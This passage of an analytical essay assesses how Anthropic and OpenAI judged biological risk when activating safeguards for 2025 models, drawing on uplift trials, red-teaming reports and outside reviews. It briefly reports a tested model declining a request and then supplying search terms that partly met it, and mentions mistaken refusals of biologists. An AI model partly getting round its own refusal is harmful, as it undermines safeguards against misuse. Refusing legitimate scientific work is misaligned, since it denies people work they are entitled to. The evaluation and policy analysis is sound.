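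The trial also did not test everything the experts had claimed. They thought the agent would help graduate students and people changing fields the most, but the trial excluded anyone with much relevant experience. Among the beginners it enrolled, whose experience varied little, those with more biology experience did not benefit significantly more from the models. Hong and colleagues do not list ChatGPT agent among the models, so the trial provides no evidence about the improvement in literature searching that SecureBio's virologists had reported. It also cannot show the effect of Claude Opus 4 alone, because participants could switch freely between models. Anthropic's models accounted for about a quarter of the text processed.

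OpenAI's specialists had also said that the real danger was a resourceful novice willing to persist. A trial that measures average effects reveals little about such people, but this one apparently included a few. Of the nine people who produced the virus without a model, five also completed DNA assembly, compared with 14 of the whole group of 76. If a model helps only people able or persistent enough to do both, a trial with four or five of them in each group could easily miss the benefit.

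### Does the null result undermine the precaution?

The strongest reason to think the trial bears on the 2025 decisions is that it came closer to measuring what the thresholds describe than any evidence the companies had. The participants were mostly undergraduates, the models included Opus 4 and o3, and the classifiers were off. The trial found no increase in completed work. In METR's post, a member of the trial's team concludes that the risk from AI in biology was lower at the time than most experts had inferred from benchmarks. If some of the doubt behind the 2025 decisions came from that inference, the doubt was too great.

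The laboratory trial's result also falls below the limit Anthropic set for its written trial. That limit was a ratio of 2.8, and the upper end of the laboratory trial's 95% interval is 2.62. Applied literally, the limit would have classed the models' effect on novices as acceptable, without the doubt that the written trial had left. The comparison is loose because the two trials measured different outcomes and the laboratory trial combined several companies' models, but it would have helped a case for keeping Opus 4 under ASL-2.

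Comparing the laboratory trial with a published risk estimate leads to a similar conclusion. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* considers a scenario in which AI enables an extra 10% of science undergraduates to make pathogens as complex as influenza and also produces significant results in a study of how people would carry out an attack. It estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic from a lone terrorist might then rise from 0.1% to 0.6%, equivalent to about 10,000 expected deaths a year. The trial tested easier tasks. On those, its interval excludes a 10-point gain but not a five-point gain, and a smaller gain could still matter when the consequences are this severe.

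Delaying the safeguards would also have done limited harm if the risk was low. METR argues in its post that a company that keeps control of a model can tighten the safeguards after a trial finds a problem. A few months at a higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. On this argument, a company could have released the models with lighter protections and waited for evidence, which would have spared biologists some mistaken refusals.

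The first argument for precaution is that a trial can take too long to inform a release decision. A developer typically has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and four new frontier models appeared while it was running. When Anthropic and OpenAI decided to activate safeguards, the people best placed to predict the trial's result expected models to make a large difference. The decisions could therefore have been sound on the evidence available, even if they turned out to be unnecessary.

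The trial may also underestimate what a determined attacker could do. Anthropic based its threshold on an attacker with funding and up to a year, while participants had 156 hours and only their pay and a bonus at stake. About 40% of participants given models never uploaded an image, though a photograph can help a model identify what went wrong. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

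Other features of the trial made the work easier than an attacker's would be. The team supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did not have to combine the separate tasks into one project. The trial also did not cover what happens after someone makes a pathogen. Götting, a SecureBio researcher quoted in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, says the operational side of developing a biological weapon is "a little less well understood" than the laboratory work. It is therefore hard to say whether the trial overstates or understates the danger overall.

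METR's post treats the trial as reassuring but still defends early safeguards. Developers need months to build classifiers and can improve them only through use, so a company that waited for a trial to show danger would start too late. Anthropic gave a similar reason for committing to safeguards before it had finished testing Opus 4. This reasoning justifies practising with the safeguards, but it is less useful for deciding how strict they should be or when a company should relax them.

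On balance, the trial weakens the claim that the 2025 models were close to enabling novices more than it weakens the case for activating safeguards. Anthropic's rule required it to show that Opus 4 was well below the threshold, and the trial alone would not have shown that, because its interval includes a more than twofold increase. OpenAI's decision is harder to judge because its framework allowed it to leave an uncertain model below High. If its Safety Advisory Group had had the trial results, it could have defended placing ChatGPT agent at High or below it, and the choice would have depended more openly on how much protection the company wanted against models it had not yet built.

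## How outsiders judged the reasoning

The people who reviewed the first activations in the summer of 2025 had only what the companies had published, since the laboratory trial came later. Those who read this material most closely tended to agree with the decisions but find the explanations poor.

### Evidence that readers could not check

Ho and Berg looked at how eight AI companies tested their models for biological risk. About 40% of Anthropic's evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's were benchmarks, which are sets of closed questions with automatic grading. Outsiders can usually find sample questions for these and see roughly what a score means. For the other evaluations, including the red-teaming and the uplift trial, Ho and Berg wrote that they could do little more than trust the companies' accounts. Anthropic disclosed the most. It described ten evaluations for Claude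 Opus 4, several with explicit risk thresholds, while OpenAI described four for o3 and gave no clear threshold for any.

They still thought Anthropic was "largely justified" in activating ASL-3, although they found no strong evidence that a model could enable an amateur to make a biological weapon. These judgments are consistent because Anthropic's rule depended on whether the company could rule out that capability, and weak evidence does little to rule it out.

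A test can be poor at proving that a model is dangerous and still be useful, because failing it is evidence of safety. Suppose, as an invented example, that there is a 20% chance that a model can give serious help. A capable model would pass the test 90% of the time, and an incapable one would pass 60% of the time because the questions are easier than the real work. A pass would raise the chance of danger only from 20% to about 27%, but a fail would lower it to about 6%. Ho and Berg similarly describe a low score on a biological benchmark as a good sign and a high score as ambiguous. By 2025 models were beating experts on most of the public benchmarks, so the low scores that could have cleared Opus 4 were missing.

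The lack of detail therefore does more damage to some decisions than to others. A reader who cannot interpret the evidence on Opus 4 cannot rule the capability out either, and has little reason to object to the safeguards. But the same reader cannot confirm that Anthropic was right to leave Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2, or to place Opus 4 below the threshold for state programmes, because those conclusions needed evidence strong enough to reassure. Ho and Berg noted that companies have an incentive to test too little or report too little, since a finding of danger brings extra safety work. An activation goes against that incentive, which makes it easier to believe than a clearance. (Anthropic's wish to practise using its safeguards pulled the other way.)

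Companies have a good reason to withhold some detail, since a grading rubric for a weapons plan would show an attacker which steps matter. Ho and Berg accepted part of this argument, but they pointed out that system cards also omit information that wouldn't help an attacker, such as who did the red-teaming or the range of possible scores in Anthropic's uplift trial. That range would have settled whether the trial's upper threshold required a score of 125%.

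STREAM, a reporting standard proposed by McCaslin and colleagues, offers two ways around the problem. A developer can show the sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government institute, and publish that body's statement about them. It can also publish a sample question with the dangerous parts blacked out. Anthropic could probably have obtained such a statement in May 2025, because the US and UK institutes were already testing Opus 4. Readers would still have had to trust a judgment without seeing the evidence behind it, but the judgment would have come from an institute that does not sell the model.

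*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of the three researchers scored the reporting separately, all three then settled the differences, and the companies had a chance to object. The researchers counted a withheld detail as disclosed if a third party had vouched for it.

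The Claude 4 report at least partly met 11 of the 23 applicable criteria for its best-documented test. The o3 report met 11 of 20 for the protocol test and 8 of 22 for the long-form questions, and the Gemini report met no more than 5 of 19 for any test. Google gave error ranges for its virology scores but no human baseline, while Anthropic and OpenAI gave the baseline but no error ranges.

None of the three reports included a sample question, a full account of how the testers had drawn out the model's abilities, or a specific result that would have changed the company's conclusion. Without a sample question, Reed and colleagues could not tell whether Anthropic's 33-question weapons knowledge test measured factual knowledge or planning, which made the test hard to interpret. Information hazards might excuse leaving out a sample, though a redacted one would have avoided most of the danger.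 They are a poor excuse for not saying what result would have changed the conclusion, because a company can usually do that without describing how to make anything dangerous.

### Why o3 was not High

A week after the launch, Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs a website that analyses AI companies' safety claims, reviewed the system card in AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent*. He thought OpenAI was right that the agent might meaningfully help novices, but complained that it had not ruled this out for its earlier models either. o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties, and OpenAI "has never explained why it thinks o3 doesn't provide meaningful uplift".

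In its published documents, OpenAI comes closest to an answer when it argues that small gains can add up to crossing a threshold. The first model to cross any threshold will usually look much like the one before it.

But the argument depends on having a reason to think o3 was below the threshold, and OpenAI offered only its judgment that its models were on the cusp. If the agent's scores could not rule out serious help, o3's very similar scores could hardly do so, so precaution seems to apply to both models or to neither. OpenAI's framework allowed it to be cautious about one model and not the other, but that does not provide the explanation Stein-Perlman was asking for.

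An argument from accumulated gains also depends on tests that can detect those gains, and OpenAI's virology test no longer could. In the o3 card, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% when they had to pick a single answer. SecureBio later ran both models in its harder format, and Reed and colleagues report that o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI's published figures had not shown this improvement. SecureBio recommended the harder format only after the o3 card came out, so OpenAI could not have followed the advice in April, but in July OpenAI was still using the single-answer format and again found no gain.

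A better answer from OpenAI would have been that beating virologists on written questions does not show that a model can make a novice capable in a laboratory, and the later laboratory trial found no increase in completed work. But this argument would also have counted against a High designation for the agent.

The omission became harder to explain in August, when OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High although SecureBio found it about level with o3. The practical difference between the two models was smaller than the difference in their labels, since OpenAI had put early versions of the new safeguards on o3 by June. OpenAI could have said that it was already treating o3 with some of the same caution, so that readers would at least have known that the line between the two models was partly administrative.

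Stein-Perlman was harsher about OpenAI's conclusion that the agent lacked dangerous capabilities in cybersecurity and AI research. He doubted that OpenAI had tested the model hard enough, and found it unclear what results would have concerned the company. As with Anthropic, the poor explanation was more troubling where the company had cleared the model than where it had added protection.

The two companies' decisions also look inconsistent with each other. Ho and Berg considered OpenAI's o4-mini broadly as capable as Claude Opus 4 and thought the companies' thresholds were similar, yet Anthropic put Opus 4 under ASL-3 and OpenAI left o4-mini below High. Outsiders cannot tell how o4-mini would have done in Anthropic's uplift trial, because each company mostly runs its own tests on its own models. Anthropic's rule for doubtful cases may fully explain the difference in protection.

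### Whether anyone had established the threat

Other critics doubted that there was yet a danger to protect against. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the research available before any of these activations. It called for a clear account of how a model's help would lead to physical harm, at every stage from the idea to the release of a pathogen, and for controlled experiments to test that account.

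They found four studies of whether language models help people plan a biological attack.

| Study | People | Comparison with the internet | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student groups, 2023 | 9 to 12 | No | Potential for uplift |
| RAND | 45 | Yes | No significant uplift |
| OpenAI, on GPT-4 | 100 | Yes | No significant uplift |
| Anthropic, on Claude 3 | Not given | Yes | "Minor uplift", significance unclear |

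The student study had drawn attention for warning that models would make pandemic agents widely accessible, but it had no comparison group, so it could not show what the students would have found with a search engine. Peppin and colleagues concluded that the models of the time did not meaningfully increase the risk, but added that it would be irresponsible to read this as a dismissal of the danger.

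Gryphon Scientific, which took part in the other three studies, helped OpenAI write its long-form questions. Deloitte bought the firm in April 2024 and later red-teamed Anthropic's Opus 4. OpenAI's and Anthropic's evidence therefore relied on one group of specialists more than their separate reports suggest.

The review's conclusion is compatible with Anthropic's. To keep Opus 4 under ASL-2, Anthropic had to show that the capability was absent, and a few small studies that found no significant effect could not show that. Models had also improved a great deal since GPT-4 and Claude 3. The objection is stronger against OpenAI, whose framework did not require proof of safety.

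Anthropic's 2025 uplift trial provided some of the evidence these critics wanted, and the later laboratory trial provided more. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, finds limited evidence in controlled studies that general-purpose models add substantially to what people can do with the internet alone. It also reports that AI agents beat the median expert at designing DNA fragments and automating laboratory work. The gap between test scores and demonstrated harm that Peppin and colleagues described therefore remained nearly two years later.

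In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, Nikki Teran of NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for choosing the High classification "even without definitive evidence of risk" and called this kind of precaution essential. She raised questions about the safeguards, such as how well they would resist jailbreaks and how OpenAI would vet researchers. She did not ask how likely the danger was or what evidence would justify removing the safeguards, so she endorsed the decision without examining the reasoning behind it.

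The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence survey supported by several governments, similarly states that developers added safeguards to their 2025 releases after pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would help novices. This account shows that precaution under uncertainty is a recognised practice across the industry. It gives weaker support for the particular decisions, because it describes uncertainty that the developers themselves had reported.

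Some of the proof that sceptics want will never exist. Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's work on AI and biology, says in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) that "you can't test biology end to end". David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, says in the same article that scientists have not agreed on how much risk AI poses in biology, and that they and policymakers are unprepared for it. Ho and Berg took the sceptics' points about manual skill and laboratory access seriously, but thought that requiring evidence on all of them might be too strict a standard.

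A sceptic could accept all this and still ask for better evidence on the stages that researchers can safely study. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports an experiment too small for statistically significant results, and recommends that future studies directly observe people at work to learn how a model helps them. Such studies would answer part of the request for a full account of the threat. They could show which steps on the route to harm a model shortens and which it leaves unchanged, details that a difference in average scores would hide. They would also bring expert testimony back into controlled studies, with experts describing what novices did instead of imagining it.

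### Testimony without a reporting standard

STREAM's 28 criteria apply to scored tests of chemical and biological knowledge. McCaslin and colleagues left red-teaming and uplift trials out of the first version because their methods differ and time was limited. They expected many of the criteria to apply to these studies too, but warned that meeting them would not be enough. An appendix gives preliminary guidance on uplift trials, but there are no separate criteria for red-teaming, which produces the evidence that is hardest to compare.

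Several of STREAM's criteria could apply to expert testimony with little change. Under them, a report should describe who made the judgments, how far they agreed, and any notable dispute about what the results meant. It should also state how long the company had to interpret the results before release and what would have led it to the opposite conclusion. Anthropic remarked that "several" red-teaming partners found Opus 4 qualitatively different, but that remark includes none of this information.

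Later papers made similar criticisms. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) objects that red-teaming tends to stop once a model produces something harmful, without checking whether anyone could use it, and that reports seldom say what the same person could have done with a search engine. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) warns that the results of red-teaming and uplift trials depend on choices such as who takes part and for how long, and that people often rely on these results without knowing when they no longer apply. The same paper cites an "emerging belief", drawn from Anthropic's red-teaming of Opus 4.6, that the model speeds up research but has no truly novel insights. It thus uses a panel's description of one model well outside the decision it was written for, and omits the panel's disagreements and ratings.

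*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) criticises OpenAI's and Anthropic's assessments for relying on the qualitative judgments of expert red teams, without control groups or statistical thresholds set in advance. The criticism is fair to the red-teaming, but Anthropic's assessment of Opus 4 also included a trial with a control group and numerical limits. The paper proposes written criteria for what counts as material help. One is whether the model's instruction is as accurate, clear and deep as that of an educator with a doctorate. Two experts could still disagree about a particular response, but readers would know what standard both had tried to apply.

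SecureBio's report on GPT-5.5, which it tested in April 2026, shows how much more a red-teaming report can disclose.

| | Deloitte on Claude Opus 4 | Survey on ChatGPT agent | SecureBio on GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Biosecurity specialists | Seven people with backgrounds in biosafety and biosecurity | Three scientists with doctorates and 36 years of laboratory work between them |
| Time | Three days | Three to five hours each | About 22 hours in total |
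| Model tested | Helpful-only and standard versions | Helpful-only version | Two pre-release versions, biological filters off |
| Comparison | Claude Sonnet 4 | Models and resources the experts knew | GPT-5.4 and notes from earlier tests |
| Published by | Anthropic, in summary | OpenAI, in summary | SecureBio |

SecureBio also listed the experts' fields, quoted some of the model's replies and acknowledged that differences in refusals made it hard to compare the model with GPT-5.4. Because the report was so specific, readers could check one of the experts' findings against the scored tests. The experts found that, in conversation, the model would decline a request and then supply search terms or an alternative that partly met it. In the automated tests, the model also gave refusals that contained partly correct answers. Agreement between testimony and scores on a specific behavior like this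 is more useful than general agreement that a model is impressive.

The report was less informative about the model's limits because GPT-5.5 refused so often in two of the experts' own specialties that they could not establish how much it knew. They thought it would probably give novices little help but might help experienced people plan. It is unclear how much of that judgment reflects the model's abilities and how much reflects its refusals. Testing a helpful-only version, which is trained not to refuse, would have separated the two.

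SecureBio follows AEF-1, a standard it helped to write. It says that it discloses which versions it tested, for how long and who paid, and that it keeps control of its analysis. Developers can ask it to remove confidential business information but cannot remove unfavourable findings. The standard's rules apply to evaluators who adopt them and publish their own reports, so they do not cover specialists whose views reach the public only through a sentence or two in a developer's system card, as most of the 2025 testimony did.

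Guidance on other methods has developed faster. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) covers trials like those in the previous section and lists STREAM among its references. NAAIMES (2026), a network of government bodies that test AI, includes both expert assessment and human uplift studies among its types of evaluation. It describes expert assessment as needing specialists to judge whether a system can do expert work at a professional level. The definition is useful, but a developer would also need a list of what to publish, and nothing comparable to STREAM seems to have appeared for red-teaming.

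### Who approved of what

The broadest outside rating of these practices is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026). Seven reviewers gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+ each for risk assessment, with OpenAI slightly ahead because of its wider range of tests and its work with outside testers. The grade covers uplift trials, outside testing and independent review across all kinds of risk, so it is not a rating of any one biological designation.

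The index recommends that Anthropic replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk, and that OpenAI make its thresholds measurable and stop its leaders from overriding the Safety Advisory Group. Mowshowitz had raised similar concerns about the Opus 4.6 decision. Numerical thresholds would make it harder to reinterpret a rule after seeing the results, but choosing the numbers would still require judgment. OpenAI, for example, set some of its thresholds for Critical by surveying experts. A poorly chosen number can also be worse than a vague phrase, as with Anthropic's threshold for the uplift trial, which was apparently impossible to reach.

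The index publishes the average of its reviewers' grades but keeps the individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell whether all seven reviewers gave a C+ or some gave a B and others a D.

| Reviewer | On the decision | On the reasoning or evidence | What they worked from | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Berg | ASL-3 for Opus 4 largely justified | Too opaque to interpret | Public documents | Feedback from SecureBio researchers |
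| AI Lab Watch | Doubt about ChatGPT agent well founded | No explanation for o3 | OpenAI's system card | None stated |
| Teran | High for ChatGPT agent praised | Praised as transparent | OpenAI's public account | None stated |
| Peppin and colleagues | Written before the decisions | Threat models and studies too weak | Published research | Authors at Cohere and Mistral AI |
| Reed and colleagues | No verdict | Reporting incomplete in all three reports | Published reports, companies' comments | Two of the three helped lead STREAM |
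| Future of Life Institute | No verdict on single decisions | C+ for risk assessment | Public documents, company survey | One reviewer formerly at the UK institute |

The outsiders' ties could bias them in different directions. Cohere and Mistral AI develop models, so their staff who worked on the review have an interest in lighter requirements for biological testing, though most of the people who wrote it worked at universities or non-profits. SecureBio has an interest in companies taking biosecurity seriously. It accepts payment for the cost of some assessments and says this payment never depends on the results.

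The critics are also not fully independent of one another. Ho and Berg considered SecureBio's virology test the most informative of the public benchmarks, and they thanked Jasper Götting, who helped create it, for his feedback. They also thanked Seth Donoughe of SecureBio and Luca Righetti, both of whom worked on STREAM. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford co-wrote both STREAM and the sceptical review by Peppin and colleagues. These connections matter little for the critics' shared complaint about thin reporting, which is easy to confirm from the system cards. They matter more for the view that the activations were justified, because that view rests on the reviewers' own judgment of how dangerous the models might be.

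None of the reviewers who endorsed a 2025 activation reported having seen the unpublished evidence. SecureBio and the US and UK government institutes had tested the models before release and knew much more, but none of them published an opinion on whether Claude Opus 4 needed ASL-3 or whether ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 should be classified as High.
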